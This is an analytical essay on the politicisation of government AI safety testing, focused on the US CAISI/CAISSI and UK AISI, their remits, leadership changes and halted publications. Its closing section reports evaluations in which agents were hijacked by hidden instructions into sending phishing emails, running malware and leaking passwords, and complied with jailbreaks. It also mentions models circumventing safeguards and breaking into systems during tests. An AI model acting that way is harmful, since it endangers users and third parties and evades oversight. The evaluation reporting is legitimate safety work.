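# How governments politicise AI safety testing, and what it does to the credibility of the results

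## Government AI testing and what it means to politicise it

A government AI testing body is a public unit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. It also tests how well the safeguards that developers build into their models prevent such use. These structured tests are called model evaluations. Most of the work is on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a small number of companies make.

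Britain and the United States set up the first government AI testing bodies in late 2023, and other governments followed. These bodies report their findings to developers and ministers, and publish some of them. A finding can embarrass a government, support a restriction on a foreign product or give one political party an argument against another. People inside and outside government therefore have reasons to want particular results. This raises the questions of how far political interests shape the tests, and how much weight to give a result they may have influenced.

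### The first institutes and how they test

The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team about four months old. Technology secretary Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the change on 26 October 2023. The institute opened on 2 November, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park, with the United States and Singapore as partners, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It took over the taskforce's testing, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept responsibility for finding uses for AI in public services, according to Markson (2023) in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. This put only a little distance between the people testing AI and those promoting it, because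 the institute was part of the department.

The department had one AI researcher in June 2023. Within a year the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its fourth progress report (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names shorten to UK AISI. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as the British launch and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

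The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave two reasons for a state to test AI itself. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where nobody else could verify the results, and tests that bear on national security draw on secret knowledge that only governments hold. The document also said that the institute would not regulate, declare any system "safe" or be responsible for a company's decision to release a model.

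Government testers in both the United States and Britain depend on developers' consent for access to their models. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's underlying capabilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that in Britain a company can withdraw cooperation at any time, and that nobody is obliged to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses.

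Then come the tests themselves. The AI Safety Institute (2024), in a paper on its approach to evaluations, described four kinds:

- Automated question sets give a broad but shallow reading. The institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
- In red-teaming, experts spend time with a model and try to draw out harmful abilities or break its safeguards. In an early exercise simple prompts broke one model's safeguards at once, and more elaborate methods took a couple of hours.
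- Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who use existing tools such as web search, since a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger.
- Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal, and record how far it gets without help.

When testing ends, the testers give feedback to the developer, send government departments the findings that concern them, and publish what the institute called "a select portion" of the results. The institute kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. An evaluation can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt or a more patient tester might still bring the ability out. Anyone who dislikes a clean result can therefore truthfully call it provisional.

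### From politicised science to politicised testing

*Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) defines politicisation as stressing the inherent uncertainty of science to cast doubt on a scientific consensus. The definition has three parts. Sound procedures have produced a finding or a body of findings. The finding carries some uncertainty, as every scientific finding does. Someone then stresses that uncertainty to advance an agenda, with no real interest in accuracy.

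They also distinguish politicisation from ordinary competitive framing, in which two camps stress different consequences of a technology, such as its harm to the environment and its benefit to the economy. They separate it from misinformation, which spreads falsehoods, because a politiciser can do the damage with true statements about what remains unknown. Interest groups and private citizens can be politicisers, as well as politicians.

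Bolsen and Druckman's definition only partly fits AI testing. There is plenty of doubt in the field, which the AI Safety Institute itself wrote had "virtually no established standards of best practice". But for the same reason, there is seldom a consensus to attack. The definition also describes an attack on an existing finding, whereas a government that owns the testing body can act much earlier, by preventing a test or keeping the result from outsiders.

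Politicisation of AI testing should therefore be defined more widely, as letting political interest decide what is tested, how it is tested, what is reported or whether a finding is believed, beyond the legitimate choice of priorities. Testing bodies have limited staff and spend public money, so an elected government may decide that they should look at cyberattacks before biased career advice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws this boundary sensibly for licensed private evaluators. It proposes that lawmakers set the criteria for which risks call for a test, and that evaluators apply those criteria consistently and issue their findings, favourable or not. Evaluators would have no say over which risks deserve regulation, partly to guard against ideological capture from within.

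A government may choose which subjects its AI tests cover, but it oversteps when it dictates the results. Cases are hard to judge when the choice of subjects largely determines the results. A government that expects an embarrassing result on some subject can drop it from the list and describe the deletion as a change in priorities. Someone who sees only the new list cannot tell whether priorities really changed or the government was avoiding the result. They also need to know when the list changed, what reasons the government gave and whether it treated similar subjects alike.

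Political framing comes in two forms. The first, partisan framing, treats a test, a testing body or a risk claim as belonging to one side of domestic politics. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the title of his statement called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", as listed on the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page. The phrase suggests that the original institute, founded under the previous president, was neither.

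Strategic framing treats testing as a tool in the rivalry between states. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by declaring that America is in a race it intends to win, and adds that whoever builds the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. Some of this framing also appears in the testing itself, as NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its access agreements. Partisan framing is likely to make the other party's supporters at home trust a result less, while strategic framing may leave domestic trust intact but reduce trust abroad.

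Neither framing proves politicisation. A minister can wrap a sound test in campaign language, and a rigged test can appear in the driest prose.

### Five points where politics can enter

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators must be able to use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and to communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, money and model access. It adds that they need the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the continuity to keep doing so. The paper focuses mainly on companies and wealthy institutions, but a government testing body gets its money from the state. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about AI in policing, extends the requirement to government, saying that an evaluator needs independence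 from the parts of government that have staked political capital on the technology's success.

The places where that independence can fail come down to five: remit, staffing, test design, publication and use of findings.

**Remit** is the list of risks and models that the body may examine. In 2023 the British list included biased outputs and discrimination. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025) reported the department's announcement in February 2025 that the body would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Such a change alone is weak evidence of politicisation, because new governments everywhere change priorities. It would be stronger evidence if the dropped subject had just produced an awkward finding, or if the risk had grown while attention to it fell. In 2024 UK AISI said that it selected models by their estimated risk, using signs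 such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. Outsiders can check a stated rule like this against the list of models that the body tested.

Evidence of politicised **staffing** would include dismissals after unwelcome results, loyalty tests in hiring, or appointments that disregard technical competence. But a testing body can favour its minister's views without any of these. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) presents a formal model in which the information that reaches a sufficiently biased policymaker takes on that policymaker's bias. If the same applies to AI testing, the absence of written instructions to testers would not prove that their results are free of political bias.

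Choosing like-minded experts can also make it harder for a government to persuade others. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, model a policymaker who must decide on a project of uncertain benefit and then get it through parliament. She does best with an adviser who shares her leaning if she wants to learn whether the project is worthwhile, but with one closer to the sceptics if she needs to persuade a sceptical parliament. By the same reasoning, a testing body close to its minister may inform the minister well but persuade few other people.

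**Test design** covers the questions, the tools the model may use, the scoring and the pass mark. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over this framework (what counts as harm, which measures to use, how to analyse the results) from the lesser power to contribute tasks within it. A government that controls the framework can bias the results even if every task is fair. The plainest sign would be unequal treatment of similar models, such as searching longer for faults in a foreign model or comparing one company's newest model with another's old one. Changing the pass mark after the scores came in would be another sign.

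Outsiders need to see a test to detect politicisation. Taylor, who set up the American body and now runs an AI company, calls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for verification against public, interpretable benchmarks. But developers can train a model on any public test, on purpose or by accident, and the score then measures memory. A held-out benchmark, a test set kept private, avoids this. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the American body. Scale's head of policy told the outlet that holding the data back is what allows people to trust the results. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions, but it doesn't help readers tell whether the tester is biased. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, outsiders can partly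 get around this by running their own tests on the same model and comparing the results.

A government can have honest reasons to withhold details when it publishes test results, because a full account of how a model helped to design a weapon could help someone build one, and companies have trade secrets. Suspicion is reasonable when the gaps follow a political pattern, such as bad results appearing for one group of developers and not for another. It is also reasonable when a report comes out on the morning of a related policy announcement, or when its summary claims more than the body supports. Presentation can mislead even without bad intent. UK AISI's first public work was a set of demonstrations at the Bletchley Park summit, and it acknowledged in a 2024 paper that these served to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations research.

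The **use of findings** can be politicised once a report is released, even if the testers did nothing wrong. Bolsen and Druckman's kind of politicisation happens at this stage, for instance when a company's allies cite a test's stated limits to dismiss its result. The opposite abuse is to overstate a finding. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined, and never to a developer or product brand in general. An official who cites a test of one model as proof about a company or a country is claiming more than the test supports.

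A document recording an instruction to change a result would settle whether a test was politicised, but such documents seldom surface. Without one, unequal treatment of similar cases is stronger evidence than the tone of a press release. Outsiders also need a way to challenge results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, argues that the legitimacy of the risk models governments use to set thresholds depends on both their technical soundness and whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge.

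### What suspicion does to a result

Credibility is how far a reported finding should change a reasonable audience's view, or how far it actually does. Experiments can measure the actual change, and the change that is justified can partly be calculated. Such calculations show that a result can lose most of its value as evidence even when nobody has tampered with anything.

The classic treatment of biased advice, *The value of biased information* by the political scientist Calvert (1985), asks how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. It concludes that, under certain reasonable conditions, listening selectively makes sense even when biased advice is no easier to get and has no appeal of its own. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the model to foreign policy and explains why. When an adviser with a known leaning recommends against it, the surprise is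 a kind of warning that a neutral adviser cannot give.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing body flags 90% of unsafe models and mistakenly flags 10% of safe ones. An unsafe model is then nine times as likely as a safe one to be flagged, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a reader thought before the test that a model had a 20% chance of being unsafe, then out of 100 such models, the tester would flag 18 of the 20 unsafe ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones. Since 18 of the 26 flagged models are unsafe, a flag should raise the reader's estimate to about 69%.

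Now the reader suspects, with a probability of 30%, that someone fixed the verdict as "unsafe" before the test began. An unsafe model then has a 93% chance of being flagged, which is the 30% chance of a fixed verdict plus the 63% chance that the test was honest and caught the problem (90% of the remaining 70%). A safe model has a 37% chance, because an honest test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. The likelihood ratio drops to about 2.5, so a flag should raise the reader's estimate that the model is unsafe from 20% to only about 39%.

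A verdict of "safe" from the same tester lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to just under 3%, as it would if the reader had no suspicions. A tester who had decided in advance to report "unsafe" would never have issued that verdict, so it can only have come from an honest test.

| Suspected chance that the verdict was fixed as "unsafe" | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance that the model is unsafe, after a flag | Chance that the model is unsafe, after a "safe" verdict |
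|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 39% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 30% | 2.7% |

*Illustrative figures: prior of 20%; an honest test flags 90% of unsafe and 10% of safe models.*

The first small suspicion does the most harm. A 10% chance that the verdict was fixed already cuts the likelihood ratio almost in half. Better science does not repair the damage. If the suspected tester had a perfect test, one that never errs in either direction, but the suspicion stayed at 30%, a flag would raise the reader's estimated probability of danger from 20% to only about 45%. An honest tester with a mediocre test would raise it to 69%. A government that wants people to believe its warnings may therefore gain more from visible independence than from better tests.

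Bias is often less all-or-nothing than in the example. A cautious tester may clear a model only on overwhelming evidence. If such a tester flags 99% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones, a flag is again about 2.5 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, but a "safe" verdict now lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 0.4%. This is closer to Calvert's point as Myers puts it, because a verdict against the tester's leaning is stronger evidence than the same verdict from a neutral tester. But Letterie and Swank show that once an adviser's leaning is strong enough, the policymaker does best to ignore the advice, and that an adviser who would favour one answer whatever the facts conveys no information.

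How much a test result should persuade readers depends on which way they think the tester leans. If they suspect a government wants bad results for a rival country's model and good results for its own industry's, they have no reason to discount a finding of danger in a domestic model or a clean result for a foreign one, but they should discount the opposite findings. Readers who suspect pressure in both directions should discount every result. When two groups suspect opposite leanings, as supporters of rival parties may, the same report can reasonably change one group's views a lot and the other's very little.

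In the table, a flag always raises the reader's estimate at least slightly, because a fixed verdict is merely uninformative. But a suspicious reader might go beyond discounting the flag and lower their estimate in response to it. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) notes that negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion, and describes conditions under which a rational but suspicious voter would react that way. Testers who know that their audience is suspicious may be tempted to soften a true warning because a partisan would have issued the same one.

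Selective publication extends the problem to unpublished results. If a testing body published every evaluation, a missing report would mean only that it had not tested the model. If it publishes only some, the developer may have refused access, the test may have found nothing worth reporting, or the findings may have been too dangerous or too inconvenient to publish. Readers who trust the body will think of the innocent explanations first, but those who believe it hides unwelcome results should treat a missing report as mild evidence of one. They should also discount the reports it does publish, because those were selected. The body could remove much of this ambiguity, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing a complete list of the models it has tested and the developers that refused it access.

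## The United States: one testing body under three names

The American testing body has stayed inside NIST, the federal measurement agency, under all three of its names, but its remit, its leadership and the public's access to its results have changed. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026).

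### The remit of 2025

Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave a political reason for the first change of name. In his June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example, and the institute he was renaming had no power to censor or regulate anyone. This was plainly partisan framing, since it presented the previous administration's testing body as a means of restricting speech and business.

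CAISI's new remit was closer to the old one than the statement implied. CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and help industry write voluntary standards. Testing continued even though, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), many people had expected a turn from safety to acceleration. By May 2026 CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that gave it models to test before release.

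Two of its new tasks do raise questions about independence. Lutnick's department told CAISI to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. The department also promised a search for vulnerabilities in both American and foreign systems, but it mentioned covert malicious behaviour only for adversaries' systems. This is defensible because a hostile government can compel its companies to cooperate in secret. But if CAISI looks for such behaviour only in adversaries' systems, it won't find out whether other systems have the same fault.

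CAISI's other task was to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. When a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia reads its comparison of an American model with a Chinese one, that comparison comes from a unit with a duty to promote the American side. It may still be accurate, but the buyer has a reason to look for a second test.

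The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, went further in the same direction. It describes a race for global dominance in AI (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). It directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate", words that Khanna (2026) later quoted in a letter to Lutnick. This is a reasonable subject for a government to choose, but the plan made strategic framing part of CAISI's remit by directing it to test for political content in one country's models.

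It also shaped how officials used the findings. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones. Lutnick thanked Trump for the Action Plan and wrote on X that DeepSeek's weaknesses "demonstrate why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. Tests of one company's models cannot support that claim about foreign AI in general.

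### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He left after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

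The Commerce Department described a change of plan. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected someone else while Burns was still going through the entry formalities. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts disagree about whether Burns ever held the post. The department did not give a reason for its decision.

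The department did not cite a conflict of interest after Burns was removed, although he would have been in charge of testing his former employer's models and a government may reasonably want to avoid that. It presumably knew his employment history when it chose him, and he could have stayed out of those tests. If the Post's account is right, the White House removed a technically qualified director because of a quarrel with a company he had already left, which comes close to a loyalty test. This is a strong suspicion but not proven, because the account is second-hand and the White House's reasoning is not on record.

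His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government. His career was in managing science, not evaluating AI models, but it would be hard to argue that he was appointed without regard to competence.

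Fall left on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. In April the department had announced him as "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, and its statement to Mitchell gave no indication that the appointment was temporary. The department called his departure a resignation, but Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House ousted both Fall and Burns, and no public evidence settles which account is true.

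Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press found in November that it still had not. The delay may just be disorganisation, but a permanent director would be better placed to refuse an improper request than someone who is also running the rest of NIST.

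### The June order and the halt to publication

The administration's AI policy had meanwhile become more cautious. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence of models getting around their safeguards and partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first restricted access to it. Trump called off signing a first AI executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026.

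The order sets up a second channel for testing models, beside CAISI. Its third section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process: the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The process has several steps:

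- The agencies measure how capable a model is of advanced cyber operations.
- They set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached it.
- The developer of such a model may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Those partners then get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.
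- The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. That role was added late, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis of the text by the lobbying firm BGR. The May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation. It had also allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. Industry pressure therefore affected at least one part of the process, the time available for a test, though the government kept twice the time those officials had asked for.

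A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

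CAISI had published only a few of its evaluations before the halt, though The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credited it with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations". That figure comes from a May announcement in which NIST counted the evaluations CAISI had completed, without saying they were public. NIST's list of CAISI's public output shows reports on four model tests up to June 2026. Two were joint tests with the British institute in 2024, of American models before their release. The others covered several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. A separate NIST report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes five. The total depends on whether one counts reports or models, but either way it is far below 40.

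CAISI was therefore publishing little even before June, and it still released some work after the halt. On 17 July it published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with the UK AISI, followed on 23 July and was updated on 12 August. The Associated Press wrote in November that the body had stopped publishing its research, which was true of the preceding weeks but not of the whole period since June. The body's web page under its newest name still displays the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news.

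All five model reports published after the 2025 renaming are about Chinese models. American models appear in them for comparison, and in the Kimi K3 report mostly as an average of the "most cyber-capable" ones. The public could therefore read about the weaknesses of Chinese models but very little about those of American models, which CAISI was also testing throughout.

CAISI has an innocent reason for some of its silence about American models. American companies hand over models before release and have secrets to protect, whereas the Chinese models were open-weight or about to be, and CAISI owed their makers no confidentiality. But this justifies silence only until a company has released the model and fixed the faults that the testers found. After that, a summary of the test endangers nobody, and the two joint reports of 2024 show that the American body could publish one.

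CAISI also dropped a subject that embarrasses China. Khanna complained that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer reported on propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan had asked for those tests. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, safeguards and resistance to attack. A government that chose its publications purely to discredit Chinese AI would hardly have left out the propaganda results. The omission fits better with a general narrowing towards cyber risks, or with officials becoming nervous about publishing anything.

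### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the order's voluntary testing framework on deadline at the beginning of August, but did not release the text. In September, CBS News could not establish what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place. Public information comes from companies that choose to speak. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for example, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

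This affects test design as well as publication. Outsiders don't know the threshold for a covered model, the tasks in the benchmark or the consequences of a bad score, so they cannot check whether the agencies apply the same rules to companies the president favours and to others. Keeping the benchmark tasks secret is good practice, but the government could publish the threshold and the consequences without revealing the tasks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

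Secrecy also weakens the administration's own position. When a company announces that it has been through the review, readers can tell only that some kind of meeting took place, not whether the model passed anything. If the company overstates the result, the government has no published standard to cite.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House

In autumn 2026 the body got its third name, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". He had asked his followers on social media about replacing the older term, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The change went beyond the testing body. By 30 September, NIST's general page on AI, first put online in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*.

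The remit hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name makes the reports harder to understand, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, while CAISSI's page applies it to commercial products in general. The name also ties the body to this president, and a successor who dislikes the term will have good reason to change it again.

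Changes in the chain of command mattered more. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal work on AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members he announced as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

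Eight days later The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the body jointly with him. If so, the invitation came in about April, before the June order and in the same spring as the Burns affair, and the White House was not simply seizing the unit from a reluctant department.

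By November, officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The body officially remained a division of the Commerce Department. An informal reporting line is in some ways worse for credibility than an open transfer, because after an open transfer Congress and the public would at least know who was responsible for a decision to withhold a report.

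### The administration's case and the critics'

The administration's best argument is about security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cyber defences, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. A detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into networks would help attackers before defenders could fix the flaws. The NSA has more expertise in such attacks than a small office in a measurement agency, and even Senator Ted Budd, who objected to the halt, welcomed the NSA's involvement.

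All this justifies classified tests and delayed reports. It does not explain why the framework is secret, or why the government will not list the models it has reviewed. It also does not fit easily with CAISI's July report on Kimi K3, which described how far the model got in a simulated attack on a company's network. The model was about to be free to download, so warning the public was surely right. The report shows that officials could tell a useful warning from a dangerous disclosure when they wanted to publish.

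The coordination argument is weaker. The government does need a single view of a dangerous model quickly, and a unit with no permanent director may struggle to get its findings to the people who decide. But the June order contributed to the problem by creating a second testing process beside the first. The people who would now supervise CAISSI are also politically responsible for the administration's AI policy, and one of them reportedly helped to order the halt. Getting CAISSI's findings to them promptly doesn't require giving them control over which findings the public sees.

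Some people also argue that moving the body closer to the president would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. It has $10 million a year and could use more, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to fund and support it better. The Associated Press reported the benefit as a hope and mentioned no actual increase. An administration that wanted to increase the body's funding could ask Congress for the money without moving it.

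The critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the halt gives some support to the fear of muting. The industry's part in it is doubtful, because OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI only days before the Journal's report. The president has promised not to hold the industry back, and he may have his own reasons to avoid alarming reports, without any company asking. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that gutted agencies, contradictory impulses and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight. Three heads in four months and a cancelled signing ceremony are better evidence of disorder than of openness to outside interests.

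Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He is right about the effect, but it began before the October appointments. The 2025 remit already listed only security risks, and a government is entitled to set that priority. Toh also said that decisions this important should be explained in public. That complaint is harder to answer, because nobody has publicly explained the removal of Burns, the halt or the secret framework.

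The administration relies on companies to check themselves. In September the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal and external reviews of their work. The administration has not said how it will monitor them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role this leaves for government testing. One answer is that a public body could check the companies' claims, but it would have to publish its findings.

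### Congress does not divide neatly by party

The first prominent congressional objection to the halt came from the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised CAISI as a trusted resource for American developers and credited it with showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", to allow publication. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), put the request more strongly than the letter, which leaves officials free to decide what is possible.

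Budd accepted the administration's aims and did not allege political interference. He argued that open results would serve those aims better, because researchers and businesses build on what CAISI publishes. Both evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek models.

Democrats were more suspicious of the administration's motives, but they also argued from the rivalry with China. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific justification for removing Burns and Fall, blocking reports and taking down documents about the testing agreements with companies, but most of his letter is about the danger of leaving Chinese models unexamined. Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on 3 August about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting access to advanced models. According to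 MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that an opaque process could drive customers to Chinese models, and they asked for an unclassified explanation and a framework set in law.

So strategic framing, even if it reduces trust abroad, has helped create bipartisan support at home for publishing results. But that support is biased towards reports on Chinese models. Members of both parties can easily demand those, while demanding bad news about American models risks looking like help for a competitor. The five senators came closest to asking for openness about American models, and even they presented it as a way to keep customers.

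In a September letter, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House also jointly asked its leaders to take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency at once. They wrote that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley was leading an investigation of OpenAI after its models broke into another company's systems during a test. That same week Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". The sharpest disagreement over whether the risks are real was thus between the president and members of both parties, although most of the letter's signers were Democrats.

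One of the three Republicans who signed, Jay Obernolte of California, wants to write CAISI into law as a permanent unit of NIST. In 2025, Lutnick changed the body's name and tasks with a press statement. A statute would make such changes harder, but it would protect published results only if it also specified who decides on publication and required them to give reasons for withholding a report. The House left for recess a day early in the week of the letter and was not due back until after the midterm elections.

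## American government tests of Chinese models

Members of both parties have asked CAISI to keep publishing its reports, which give enough detail for outsiders to check much of the reasoning. Its three main evaluations cover DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026). The measurements are mostly sound, and several favour the Chinese models. Some of the comparisons are weak, as is much of what officials said about them.

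### What CAISI measured

The first evaluation compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. It solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

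CAISI also tested the models as agents, which act for a user through tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read. R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model, but it was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on passwords. CAISI separately measured how often the models complied with plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

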